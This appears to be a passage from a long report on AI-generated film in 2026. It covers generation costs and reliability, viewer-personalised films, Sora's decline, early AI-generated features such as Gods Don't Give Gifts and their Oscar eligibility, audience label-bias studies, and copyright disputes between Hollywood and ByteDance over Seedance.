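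Cost is less of an obstacle for a short alteration. At Seedance's price, a new five-minute ending would cost $45 if the fan kept all the generated footage, or $450 if the fan kept one second in ten. *We Made an 'Off Campus' Microdrama for $150 Using AI* (Patton, 2026) describes how reporters at TheWrap made a spoof of the television series *Off Campus* in June with StoReel, a tool that lets people generate their own micro-dramas. They spent $150, which is low for a production but high for an evening's entertainment.

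Replacing an actor throughout a two-hour film is harder. If the actor appears in every scene, a fan has to process 480 clips of 15 seconds and check that the new face stays the same in all of them. Processing them all once would cost $1,080. A few obsessive fans would surely do it, and everyone else would wait for them to post the result.

### Ordering a film from a streaming service

In an April 2023 interview with *Collider*, Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, imagined a viewer coming home and asking a streaming service for a film with their own photorealistic avatar and Marilyn Monroe's. The viewer would ask for a romantic comedy, or "rom-com", to make up for a rough day, and the AI would write a competent story with dialogue that imitated the viewer's voice. Winter Is Coming's *Avengers director Joe Russo thinks we’ll see a fully AI movie* (2023) quotes Russo as saying that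 the film would last 90 minutes.

Russo also predicted a fully AI-generated film within two years. In *Three Years Ago Today, "Avengers" Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, Landymore (2026) notes that Russo sits on the boards of several AI companies and judges both predictions to have failed. That verdict was a little harsh on the prediction of a fully generated film, which came true late. Jackson had already premiered *Strings*, and longer-staffed productions followed in May and December. But no major streaming service appeared to offer anything like the Monroe film by early December 2026.

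Luma's Amit Jain has a similar ambition. He told Rottenberg (2025), in *If Anyone Can Make A Movie Now*, that he wanted to be able to generate two hours of video for every person every day. The video might be a comedy about your colleagues or a thriller set in your home town. He said this would happen when prices were about a thousand times lower.

His August 2025 estimate still looks about right. At the price reported in July 2026, two hours of Seedance video cost $1,080, so two hours a day would cost over $32,000 a month. A thousandth of that is about $32 a month, which is more than most people pay for a streaming service but not absurdly more.

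Reliability may be the harder problem. Cardoza can throw away a bad clip, but a viewer who has had a rough day wants to sit down and watch. If each of the 360 clips in a 90-minute film has a chance p of being acceptable, and the failures are independent, then

chance of a film with no bad clips = p³⁶⁰

If 99% of clips are acceptable, the chance of a clean film is 2.7%. The service would need 99.8% of clips to be acceptable to produce a clean film about half the time. Software could check the clips and replace the failures, and many viewers would forgive a strange hand or two. Longer clips would also help. Still, a tool that works very well for a patient filmmaker may be nowhere near good enough for films made by viewers.

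Jain called the video models of the time, including Luma's, "quite dumb." He said they were good at generating pixels, but he needed an AI that could tell a funny joke. Language models can now write a complete script, but a romantic comedy also has to be funny and romantic to the particular person who ordered it.

Studios have considered a more modest version, in which they personalise the story without the viewer having to ask. Yves Bergquist, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Rottenberg that a studio could deliver a slightly different story to someone who preferred certain characters. Danae Kokenos, head of technology innovation at Amazon MGM Studios, said in May 2025 that giving people different experiences with their favourite characters was "not quite solved yet".

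### Making episodes in a licensed world

A company can also make filmmaking easier for viewers by supplying characters and a setting, along with permission to use them. Edward Saatchi's company Fable did this with Showrunner, which it launched in the summer of 2025, starting with an animated series called *Exit Valley*. "You can go in and start making scenes and episodes," Saatchi said in GamesBeat's *Amazon invests in Fable’s Showrunner ‘Netflix of AI’ interactive streaming platform*. Users could also remix existing scenes or put themselves into an episode, according to eWeek's *'Netflix of AI’ Platform Lets Users Create & Remix TV Shows* (2025).

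Fable had earlier attracted attention with AI-generated episodes of *South Park*. An established series is easier for an AI to continue because its characters already have habits and running jokes. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Showrunner* concluded that the system could add a hundredth episode to a long-running show but not write a good second episode of a new one. This is a problem for Fable, which doesn't own a long-running show.

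Showrunner was still an early test version when BGR's *The 'Netflix Of AI' Claims To Let You Create And Stream* described it. Users signed up through a Discord chat channel with almost 18,000 members. Fable planned to charge $10 to $20 a month for enough credits to make hundreds of scenes. Even at $20 for 200 scenes, each scene would cost 10 cents, whereas a 15-second Seedance clip costs $2.25. Showrunner's price is probably so low because its animation is simple.

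Saatchi himself acknowledged that "maybe nobody wants this and it won't work." Joining a Discord channel suggests curiosity, but it doesn't show that someone made an episode or came back to make another. Showrunner did not appear to have become a mass service by December 2026. Inquisitr also credits Fable with the feature *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which people watch in the ordinary way. According to Roger Cheng's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (2026), the film comes from Zack London, the AI artist behind the YouTube channel Gossip Goblin.

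Disney had the old, well-loved characters that Fable lacked. In December 2025 it announced a three-year agreement to let users of OpenAI's Sora generate short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*. Disney+ would show a selection of them. According to Disney, the licence covered "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded performers' likenesses and voices, so users could not have recast a film with real stars the way people were doing on Seedance. A fan could have used Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor, but only a drawn or animated Luke Skywalker.

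Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would have paid for the characters in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, instead of a cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). So the agreement gives little idea of what a studio would charge a viewer to use its characters for an evening.

The two companies still had to negotiate final contracts when OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. They then abandoned the partnership, and no money had changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI ended access for outside developers in September.

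404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* concluded that when a company puts AI slop on a product people pay for, "no one wants it". But according to the same article, Disney never opened the service that would have let people use its characters, so viewers had no chance to reject it. Sora itself, which several million people tried, is better evidence about demand.

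### Sora lost half its users

OpenAI released the Sora app at the end of September 2025, and it reached a million downloads in five days. Monthly downloads rose to 3.2 million in November, when an Android version came out, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to the analytics company Appfigures, cited in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*.

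Downloads normally fall after a big launch because most curious people already have the app, so the number who kept using it is more informative. Daily users peaked at about 1 million and soon fell to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. People had downloaded the app about 9.6 million times by the end of January, so only around one download in twenty was in use on a typical day. Some of those users were presumably watching other people's videos.

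Interest also faded outside the app. Sherwood News found that in the first half of December only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views. Some accounts that had reposted the best Sora clips stopped after a few weeks.

OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora besides the decline in users. The app cost about $1 million a day to run, and OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. If the cost stayed level as the audience shrank, it rose from about $1 to about $2 a day for each daily user, or about $60 a month. A ChatGPT Plus subscription, which included Sora, cost $20 a month. With costs that high, OpenAI might well have closed Sora even if it had been moderately popular.

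Sora was also a limited test. Its clips lasted 10 to 25 seconds, enough for a joke but not for a story. OpenAI at first let users generate famous characters, then tightened the rules after complaints, so some people may have left because they could no longer get the characters they wanted. A service with longer videos and a full set of Disney characters might have kept them longer. Even so, Sora was free, easy to use and well known, and most people who tried it soon stopped using it.

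### Do viewers want to make films?

Supporters of films made by viewers point out that fans already write fan fiction, draw comics and recut trailers by hand. The venture capitalist Sunny Dhillon (2025) makes this argument in *AI video has come for Hollywood. Is it ready?* He thinks studios could earn money by licensing the activity, for instance by letting Paramount+ subscribers make their own short *SpongeBob* episodes. In the long run, he expects that viewers who can't find anything they like will have a show generated for them on the spot. Dhillon invests in young companies and calls himself extremely bullish on the technology.

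The numbers usually offered in support are less clear. Disney's *New Collaboration Puts Fan Creativity Front and Center* cites internal TikTok data showing 6.5 million daily posts about film and television in 2025, but those include reviews, jokes and arguments as well as new versions of the stories. Gamble reports in *TikTok & Disney Announce First-of-Its-Kind Partnership to Bring Creator Videos to Disney+* that a Deloitte survey found 52% of self-described fans watch or look for fan-made content. This is evidence of an audience for other fans' work, which would support Cardoza more than Russo.

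Jain argues that a video made for one person will be better than one made for 100 million people, which has to aim for the lowest common denominator. This seems wrong about many films. People often love a story because it showed them something they would never have thought to ask for, and a director with a strange idea can find a large audience for it.

Whether personalised films would be dull depends partly on how much the viewer puts in. A viewer who asks only for "a rom-com" will probably get a typical one. Describing the characters, the quarrel and the last line will produce a more individual film, but this is much of a screenwriter's work. A service could reduce this problem by learning a viewer's tastes, though it would then tend to repeat whatever the viewer liked last time. Ken Williams, who runs the Entertainment Technology Center at the University of Southern California, told Rottenberg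 that people in the industry worry about AI trapping audiences in that way.

The Observer's columnist feared a stream of video so pleasing that nobody could turn it off, in which art would "only give you what you want." That is hard to reconcile with Sora, which about half its daily users stopped using within months. The columnist also assumes that knowing what kind of film you will get spoils the surprise, but a person can order a murder mystery without knowing who did it. The fear could still prove justified if the films become much longer and better.

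People also enjoy having seen the same thing as everyone else. A writer for SlashFilm found Russo's idea "kind of cool" but thought it would take away the communal side of popular culture. That loss would hurt personalised films too. A new ending to *Game of Thrones* is interesting because millions of people saw the old one and many of them hated it. If everybody watched a different series, there would be little point in showing anyone your improved version. Viewer-made alterations depend on films that many people have seen, so they seem more likely to grow up around Hollywood's output than to replace it.

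Younger viewers have taken to using AI, but many oppose it in entertainment, according to Roger Cheng's *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (2026). Those attitudes are compatible, since a person can enjoy making a silly clip for friends and still object when a studio does it for money. But a company that expects young people who like chatbots to subscribe to generated films may be disappointed.

In August 2026 Disney tried again with TikTok. Under the agreement, TikTok's creators get access to material from hundreds of Disney films and series, and Disney+ will show a selection of their short videos. Lang (2026), in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, points out that this resembles the Sora plan, with the main difference that creators will work with existing footage and other Disney material instead of generating new scenes from prompts. Disney evidently still believes that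 its subscribers will watch fans' work, but it is no longer counting on many of them wanting to generate it.

That fits what happened to Cardoza. In 2024 he made a ten-minute AI fan film set in the world of *The Batman*, and millions of people watched it before a copyright complaint took it offline. He had started as a fan using somebody else's characters, but the film mattered because other people wanted to see it. Netflix and Hulu contacted him, and a year later he was running his own studio.

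## What the first AI-generated features achieved, and whether audiences want them

Rhett Reese's February forecast was about whole films, and by early December 2026 there were several to test it against. Besides Hooroo Jackson's *Strings*, four AI-generated features had found some kind of audience. Two came from the AI company Higgsfield, one played at the Tribeca festival in New York, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. These films show that filmmakers can fill well over an hour of screen time with generated pictures. It is harder to say whether the films are any good, or whether many people will pay to see one.

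### Two features from a company that sells AI tools

Higgsfield, a San Francisco start-up, made *Hell Grind*, the 95-minute film that ByteDance promoted at Cannes in May. It screened at the Marché du Film, the trade market alongside the festival. Companies pay to screen films there, so the screening doesn't mean that the festival's selectors admired the film. Patton (2026), in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You*, reports that critics called the plot nonsensical, although the visuals impressed some of the audience.

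A better video model would not have fixed the plot, because the model makes a few seconds at a time from what the filmmakers give it. Somebody still has to make sure that what a character does in the seventieth minute follows from what she learned in the tenth. Higgsfield also had limited reason to care about the plot. According to Patton, the company doesn't claim to be a film studio, and it uses its features to teach people filmmaking and draw them to its own product, Cinema Studio. Spectacular shots are useful for that whether or not anyone can follow the story. *Hell Grind* is therefore decent evidence of how good generated pictures had become by May, but not of how good a story someone could tell with them.

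Higgsfield's next feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, came out online on 6 August and runs 110 minutes. It is a violent drama about drugs and rap in the London underworld, written by Timothy Planagan, who had worked in independent film. It should be a harder test for AI than a fantasy spectacle, because crime dramas depend on scenes of people talking in rooms. Viewers have a lifetime's practice at noticing when a face looks wrong, and AI saves the least money on such scenes.

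The film persuaded Boykey Sidley (2026), who writes the *Crossed Wires* column for the South African news site Daily Maverick, that "a new kind of movie" might burn Hollywood, though he acknowledged having watched about 10 minutes of it. That is long enough to judge the faces and the lighting, but not whether the plot makes sense or whether anyone would want to watch the other 100 minutes. People made the same leap in February when they took a good 15-second clip as evidence about whole films.

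### A massacre that nobody could film

*Dreams of Violets*, the film at Tribeca, has a much better reason to exist. The 75-minute docudrama by the Iranian-born Koosha brothers reconstructs the massacre of protesters in Iran in January 2026, when a near-total communications blackout made ordinary filming impossible. According to a June column by Boykey Sidley, the Kooshas used no cameras, sets or actors, and fed journalists' reports, photographs and eyewitness accounts into their video models. He calls the film the first fully AI-generated feature in a major festival's official programme.

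A conventional director could have told this story by building Iranian streets in another country and hiring actors, some of whom might have worried about relatives in Iran. That would have cost millions and probably taken years. The Kooshas had a feature ready about five months after the events. Roger Avary's argument that AI makes unaffordable films possible is most convincing here, even though the Kooshas lacked his connections.

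The running time also makes their reported budget of less than $2,000 a little easier to believe as the cost of AI tools. At Seedance's reported price, generating 75 minutes of video once costs $675, so they could have discarded about two-thirds of their footage.

Realistic generated pictures are an awkward choice for this subject, though. Filmmakers have long used drawn animation for events that nobody recorded, and viewers can see at once that a drawing is a reconstruction. Realistic generated footage lacks that cue. Tribeca's audience knew what it was watching, but somebody who sees 20 seconds on a phone may not, so clips could circulate as evidence of the massacre. Officials who want to deny the massacre could then point to the fake footage to discredit real evidence.

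The festival's invitation is still the best endorsement any of the year's AI-generated features received, since its programmers could have chosen thousands of other films. They may have picked this one as much for its subject as for its execution.

### How 31 people made *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Of these features, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has the fullest account of how it was made. Zack London directed the science fiction film for Edward Saatchi's company Fable. *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the process, drawing on coverage of a documentary about the production.

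Before anyone writes a prompt, the crew decides what a character wants in a shot and where the camera goes, prepares reference pictures, works out where everybody stands and moves, and records the actors' voices. The crew may throw out a generated version if a gesture comes at the wrong moment or a glance goes in the wrong direction. Razvan Ilinca, the editor, recuts the picture or the sound when the generated footage doesn't match the recorded voice.

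That last step suggests that the acting in such a film is most likely to go wrong in its timing, because the editor has to fit an actor's voice to an AI-generated face. On an ordinary set, the voice and face belong to the same person, so a pause and the look that goes with it happen together. If the only usable AI clip has a short pause, the scene has to have one too, and a whole film of such compromises could easily feel slightly mistimed.

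The musician Grimes plays an aristocrat who visits a dealer in the slums. She recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles and could stretch a word or cut a line short, while AI supplied her face and movements. Popular AI points out that she can take credit for how a line sounds, but nobody outside the production can tell who shaped her character's movements, such as the way she turns to leave. Inquisitr says she makes "a brief physical appearance", but that is probably loose wording, because the same article says AI made every image.

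London told CBS News that his team of about 31 put in 60-hour weeks for a year. If all of them had worked that much, the total would be

31 × 60 × 52 = 96,720 hours

or more than 46 years of ordinary full-time work. The true figure is surely lower, since a voice actor doesn't need a year to record a part. But even a core team of ten would have worked 31,200 hours, or 15 full-time years. At the wage of $10,000 a month assumed earlier for Avary's budget, those ten people would cost $1.2 million for the year, well over double the $450,000 that his rate allows for a 90-minute film.

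Reese was wrong, for now, that one person at a computer could make a film, at least one meant for cinemas. The crew did shrink as he predicted, since a conventional effects spectacle can employ hundreds of artists. London calls AI "a new form of CGI" for images that would otherwise be "prohibitively expensive", much like Avary's claim that it is all just visual effects. London also hired some of the people whose jobs seemed most at risk in February. Several actors supplied voices, and a Foley artist, Marian Balan, made sound effects that a video model could have generated.

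Some of these jobs were outside Hollywood. Grimes recorded in Los Angeles, but London joined from Stockholm, and the editor and sound engineer worked from Romania. When a film has no shoot, crew members have little reason to live near one another. This is convenient for them, but it weakens the hope that AI production will bring work back to Los Angeles.

### In what sense it is the first

Cheng described *Gods Don't Give Gifts* as the first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release in the United States. The Hollywood Reporter, as quoted by Inquisitr, more cautiously called it the first major one "as far as anyone can tell". Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) adds that the film was the first AI film to get a rating, an R, from the Motion Picture Association.

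The film seems to be the first generated feature to get an ordinary commercial run, with tickets on sale to anyone. *Strings*, *Hell Grind* and *Dreams of Violets* all came before it, and at least one earlier generated feature had played in a cinema at a festival. The December run was very small, just a week at the Laemmle NoHo 7 in North Hollywood, which is the sort of engagement producers arrange to qualify for awards. The wide release comes on 22 January 2027, and some of the big chains have said they will show the film.

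### Why the film tells four stories

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* consists of four stories, which London says are about people using strange tools to satisfy primal needs. In one episode, a man fights a mollusc to the death in a virtual world. In a frame story, a prophet rails against a world run by AI. *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (Takahashi, 2026) reports London's view that civilisation doesn't collapse in these stories and the world "just bumbles onwards" despite the horror.

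An anthology suits video models. Each clip can differ a little from every other clip showing the same person or room, and if a story uses n clips, the number of pairs that could disagree is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A single 90-minute story made from 15-second clips has 360 clips, and so 64,620 pairs of clips to keep consistent. Dividing the same 90 minutes into four equal, separate stories gives 90 clips per story and 16,020 pairs in total, about a quarter as many. This is a simplification, because no character appears in every shot, but it shows how much easier continuity becomes when filmmakers can replace the whole cast every 20 minutes or so. The writers also don't have to sustain one plot for 90 minutes, which *Hell Grind* apparently failed to do.

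Covered faces may also help, because lip movements were among Seedance 2.0's known faults and a covered mouth hides them. Grimes's character wears a mechanical-looking mask that Grimes helped design, and a faceless guard follows the character around. Kavan Cardoza's Last Lost Boy also wears a mask.

None of this proves that the technology determined the form. London made his name with online shorts, so he might well have chosen an anthology even with cameras and a large budget. Science fiction also used masks long before filmmakers had to generate lip movements. A better test will be a generated two-hour drama that follows two unmasked characters through one story and gets good reviews from critics who have watched all of it.

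### The Academy's decision

Fable wanted *Gods Don't Give Gifts* to compete for the Oscar for best animated feature, but the film is not among the 38 qualifiers listed in the Academy's *99TH ACADEMY AWARDS ®* (2026). Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), citing IndieWire, reports that the Academy's animation branch rejected it under the category's definition. That definition says characters or objects in an animated film appear alive because of "movement created for them, by any human means".

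The ruling surprised some observers. When the Academy published its new rules in May, Creative Bloq, in *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?*, read them as barring AI only from the acting and writing awards, and thought a film made with AI could still compete as animation. That reading was reasonable because the new restrictions named only those categories. The branch based its ruling on its definition of animation instead.

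Fable has a reasonable argument against the decision. The phrase "any human means" is broad, and computers have created some of the movement in animated films for decades. For example, a program calculates the position of each hair on a running dog, so no artist has to draw it. El Khyat (2026) reports in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* that Saatchi argues AI was a creative tool for his team and did not replace human creativity.

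But the Academy's side of the argument seems stronger. An animator at Pixar poses a character to give her an expression, and the computer fills in the hair. London's crew describes the expression, the model generates it, and the crew accepts or rejects the result. That is real creative work, but it resembles directing an actor. Directors choose between takes and ask for changes, and nobody says they created the actor's movements. By this reasoning, Fable has a better claim to the best director award, for which it has also submitted the film.

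Saatchi and London plan to appeal, and they have an encouraging precedent. In 2022 the Academy at first rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½*, whose animators had worked over live-action footage. It reversed the decision after reviewing background material from the filmmakers, according to GamesRadar's *After being rejected by the Academy, Richard Linklater's Apollo 10 ½*. Fable can submit similar material, starting with its documentary about the production. But Linklater's team could show that artists had drawn the movement. Fable would have to show something comparable for movement generated by a model, which looks difficult unless the crew controlled that movement much more closely than anyone has described so far.

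The decision covers only the animation award. Fable has also entered the film for adapted screenplay and visual effects, and the *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS®* allow the Academy to ask entrants how they used AI and how much of the work has a human author. Before the final vote on visual effects, members have to watch reels that show shots before and after the effects work, but a fully generated film has no obvious "before" shots.

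The decision matters less to the broader argument about AI than it may seem, because eligibility isn't a judgement of quality and many successful films are never in contention for an Oscar. But it complicates Fable's sales pitch, because the team was presenting the film to cinemas as animation and the Academy had just said that it wasn't. "We're calling it animation," Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter, explaining that the film feels more natural in that category and that the first task was to make cinema owners comfortable.

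### What the opening can and cannot prove

Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, describes the early reviews of the film as mixed. Such reviews are better than many opponents of AI would have predicted, but well short of "tremendous", Reese's word for the film that a director of Christopher Nolan's talent would make.

No box-office figure for the opening appeared to be public by 5 December, and one would be little evidence of wider demand anyway. If the cinema gives the film five showings a day on a 150-seat screen, the seven-day run has 5,250 seats, or $78,750 in sales at $15 each. London could fill all of them with admirers from the Los Angeles area, without any ordinary filmgoers attending.

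He has enough admirers to try. Inquisitr reports that he has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers and quotes Saatchi as saying that his work has had over a billion views. His fans include Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. His following is slight evidence against Heather Anne Campbell's description of the tools as "averaging machines", because people don't usually follow an artist for years if the work is generic.

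Saatchi compares the film's prospects to those of *Iron Lung*, a self-distributed horror hit by the YouTuber Mark Fischbach. He told Takahashi that the film's trailer had 16 million views across platforms. If one view in a hundred led to a $15 ticket sale, the film would take $2.4 million. Cinemas usually keep around half, leaving about $1.2 million, the yearly cost of a ten-person core team on the assumption used above. A film of this size could therefore come close to paying for itself if a tiny share of the people who had heard of it bought tickets. But the trailer's views may overstate demand for tickets, because watching it is free, many of the views came from outside the United States, and some people watched because they were angry.

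A success in January would also be hard to interpret. Cheng groups London with Fischbach, Curry Barker and Kane Parsons, all YouTubers who have tried to take their followings into cinemas. London's fans might fill the seats even if audiences in general are no keener on AI than before.

Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) claims there is "overwhelming evidence" that people don't want to watch AI films. Its example is Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, for which he experimented with AI and which critics savaged at Cannes. This suggests that a famous director's talent doesn't protect such a film from bad reviews. But critics at Cannes aren't typical viewers, and one badly received documentary isn't overwhelming evidence.

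### What people say about AI in films

Surveys partly support Stereogum. Cheng reported opposition among young viewers in November, and data that the research firm NRG gathered for the article on Generation Z, roughly the people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, show the same opposition. This age group matters to cinemas because young people go more often than their parents do. They also follow YouTubers, so London needs the viewers who say they dislike his method.

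Opposition seems to depend on what the AI is used for. The British respondents to YouGov's poll were more willing to accept it for dubbing and visual effects than for filmmaking in general. That should be more encouraging for Jon Erwin than for Paul Schrader, who wants to generate his cast with AI.

Many people also want to know when something was made by AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell.

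Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, told Cheng that he was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August when an animated segment began to look wrong to him, "somehow both repetitive and different every time". This describes well how video models fail, since stock patterns make the footage repetitive while the new random noise behind each clip changes details that should stay the same. Rampe found the segment "really off-putting". Roth admitted that some scenes used generative AI, and people attacked him for it on social media.

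However, viewers like Rampe notice the AI that looks bad and can't count the AI shots they miss. Viewers also think some shots are AI when they aren't, as Erwin said some critics of *Young Washington* had. If audiences can't reliably see the difference, their reactions will depend heavily on what they have heard about how a film was made.

### What happens when the label changes and the work does not

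Psychologists can test this directly by showing everyone the same work and changing only what people are told about its origin. Any difference in ratings is then due to the label. The best-known experiments have used pictures, poems and stories that take a few minutes to view or read, rather than feature films.

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made paintings randomly labelled as the work of a human or an AI. People gave the paintings with the human label higher scores for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found the same bias in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, which reports six experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. The bias appeared even when people said they couldn't tell AI art from human art, and even when they believed a person and an AI had made the picture together.

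That second result is bad news for Fable. Saatchi tells sceptical cinema owners that the film is "human-made", with a human story and a human team. London makes the same point about his 31 colleagues. It's true, and it may win over some people who imagine that he made the film by typing one sentence. But if the experimental results also hold for films, telling audiences about the human team will not remove the penalty for mentioning AI.

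The label can even reverse a preference. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked 696 people to judge poems by AI and by well-known poets. Those who knew nothing about the authors tended to prefer the AI's poems, but people who believed a poem came from AI rated it lower, whoever had written it. This supports Reese against the critics who told him the Cruise–Pitt clip looked terrible, since some of them may have been judging the label. The study is weaker evidence against Campbell than it seems, because readers may have liked the AI's poems for being easier to understand, and she described more or less that kind of machine, one that produces accessible, slightly conventional work.

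A high rating doesn't mean that someone will buy a work. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College tried to measure both ratings and purchases in an experiment described in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025). They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and gave it to more than 650 Americans. Half of them knew that AI had written it, and the rest thought that Brown had. Participants rated the story after reading the first half, and could then read the ending if they gave up some of their fee or did some dull transcription work.

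People who knew the story was by AI rated it as more predictable and less authentic. But they were willing to give up just as much money and time to find out how it ended, and they spent as long reading. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI than for the same story by a human, though many of them apparently wouldn't have.

The experiment may be a better guide to streaming and phone serials than to cinema. The participants had already read half the story when they decided whether to pay, so they wanted the ending. Serial viewers are often in a similar position, because they watch the first episodes free and then pay to find out what happens next. Filmgoers have to decide before seeing anything, when the label is most of what they know.

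### Why audiences can object to AI films and still watch them

Audience behaviour fits that distinction fairly well. Cardoza's series and China's generated serials both draw large audiences, but they are free or cheap, and a bored viewer can leave after ten seconds. Seeing a film in a cinema costs $15 and takes an evening. Nobody has yet shown that large numbers of people will spend that much money and time on a fully generated film.

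A survey question about AI in entertainment also prompts people to think of the worst examples they have seen. Saying no is easy, and many people have a principled reason to, such as sympathy for actors. When they later come across a specific story about a monster, they may want to know what the monster does. That curiosity doesn't make their objection insincere.

Another, simpler explanation is that the people who object are often not the people who watch. A film that sells two million tickets in the United States has reached well under 1% of the population. If four in five people refused to watch generated films, the remaining fifth would be an audience of more than 60 million. Majority opposition therefore hardly matters to a small film like London's, as long as the minority is keen to watch.

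A major studio is in a different position because it needs nearly everyone. Using AI in an expensive film makes financial sense only if

saving from AI > share of audience lost × expected revenue

Suppose a studio expects $200 million back from a film and can save $5 million by generating some of the effects. Losing 2.5% of the audience would cancel out the saving, so the studio should generate the effects only if it expects a smaller boycott than that. This gives studios a strong reason to use AI quietly, since viewers who don't notice it won't stay away. The example also suggests that public hostility protects jobs better on the biggest films than on small ones, where a producer like Avary may have no affordable alternative.

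The wide release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* on 22 January should provide better evidence of audience demand than the opening in North Hollywood. Ticket sales in the first weekend will mostly reflect how many fans London has. The second weekend will be more informative, because his fans will already have seen the film and any further tickets will go to people who heard from others that it was worth seeing.

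## Consent, copyright and what a filmmaker can sell

Ruairí Robinson's clip showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting, and neither had agreed to the use of his face. That objection would stand however good or bad the fight looked. The studios also objected that Seedance generated characters they owned, and they believed it had been trained on their films.

The studios' and actors' complaints depend on different laws. Copyright covers films, scripts and distinctive characters such as Spider-Man, but not a person's face. American actors who want to stop strangers from using their likeness rely mainly on state laws, which vary, and on union contracts if the user has signed one. The Cruise–Pitt clip showed two actors and no obvious studio character, so it was a strong example of the actors' complaint. The clips of Spider-Man were much better evidence for the studios.

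### From legal threats to a pact

Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), accused ByteDance of launching "a service that operates without meaningful safeguards against infringement", according to Screen Daily. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told The New York Times that no company bound by its contracts could have made such a video without the actors' "specific, informed consent".

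Disney, Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters within about a week. Disney called the use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", and Warner accused ByteDance of training the model on its material, according to ArcaMax. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards. The Motion Picture Association replied on 20 February with its own cease-and-desist letter, saying it needed "far more than general statements" and giving the company a week to list the steps it had taken. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* describes the letter as the association's first to a major AI firm.

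TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* pointed out that most studios had pressed OpenAI quietly over Sora, and that attacking ByteDance loudly would make them look like defenders of artists just before union negotiations. That motive doesn't make the complaint wrong. But Disney had agreed to let Sora's users generate its characters, so it evidently objects much more to uses it doesn't control than to generated characters themselves.

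ByteDance's safeguards in its editing app CapCut include an invisible watermark and a block on uploading pictures of real faces or copyrighted characters. *The Batch* noted in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that it was unclear whether the safeguards also covered people who use Seedance through other companies' software. The block on faces also prevents directors from uploading pictures of actors who have consented.

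On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding covering Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that ByteDance offers these models through services including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. Rivkin credited ByteDance with "meaningful guardrails", according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

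Neither side has explained what the guardrails are, so outsiders can't tell whether they work or notice if ByteDance loosens them. The pact is not a licence, and the studios don't appear to be getting any money from it. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* argues that the pact deals with Seedance's output far more than its training data. That seems right, since a company can stop its model from drawing Iron Man without saying how the model learned what he looks like.

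Customers kept buying Seedance with the safeguards in place. By November, half of its revenue came from outside China, and that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). The article attributes the growth to the copyright agreements, but Seedance had only just gone on sale abroad and would probably have grown quickly without them.

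None of the studios appeared to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December 2026. The company does face a lawsuit alleging that it scraped YouTube videos to train an older video model, MagicVideo, and MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that the case can go ahead. The pact may soon be tested, since TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) reports that the company plans to release the new model that month.

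The studios have sued other companies. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, Warner followed, and in September all three sued MiniMax, a Chinese maker of video models. Midjourney answered that it learns patterns from its training material as any artist would, and that it can't police tens of millions of users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*.

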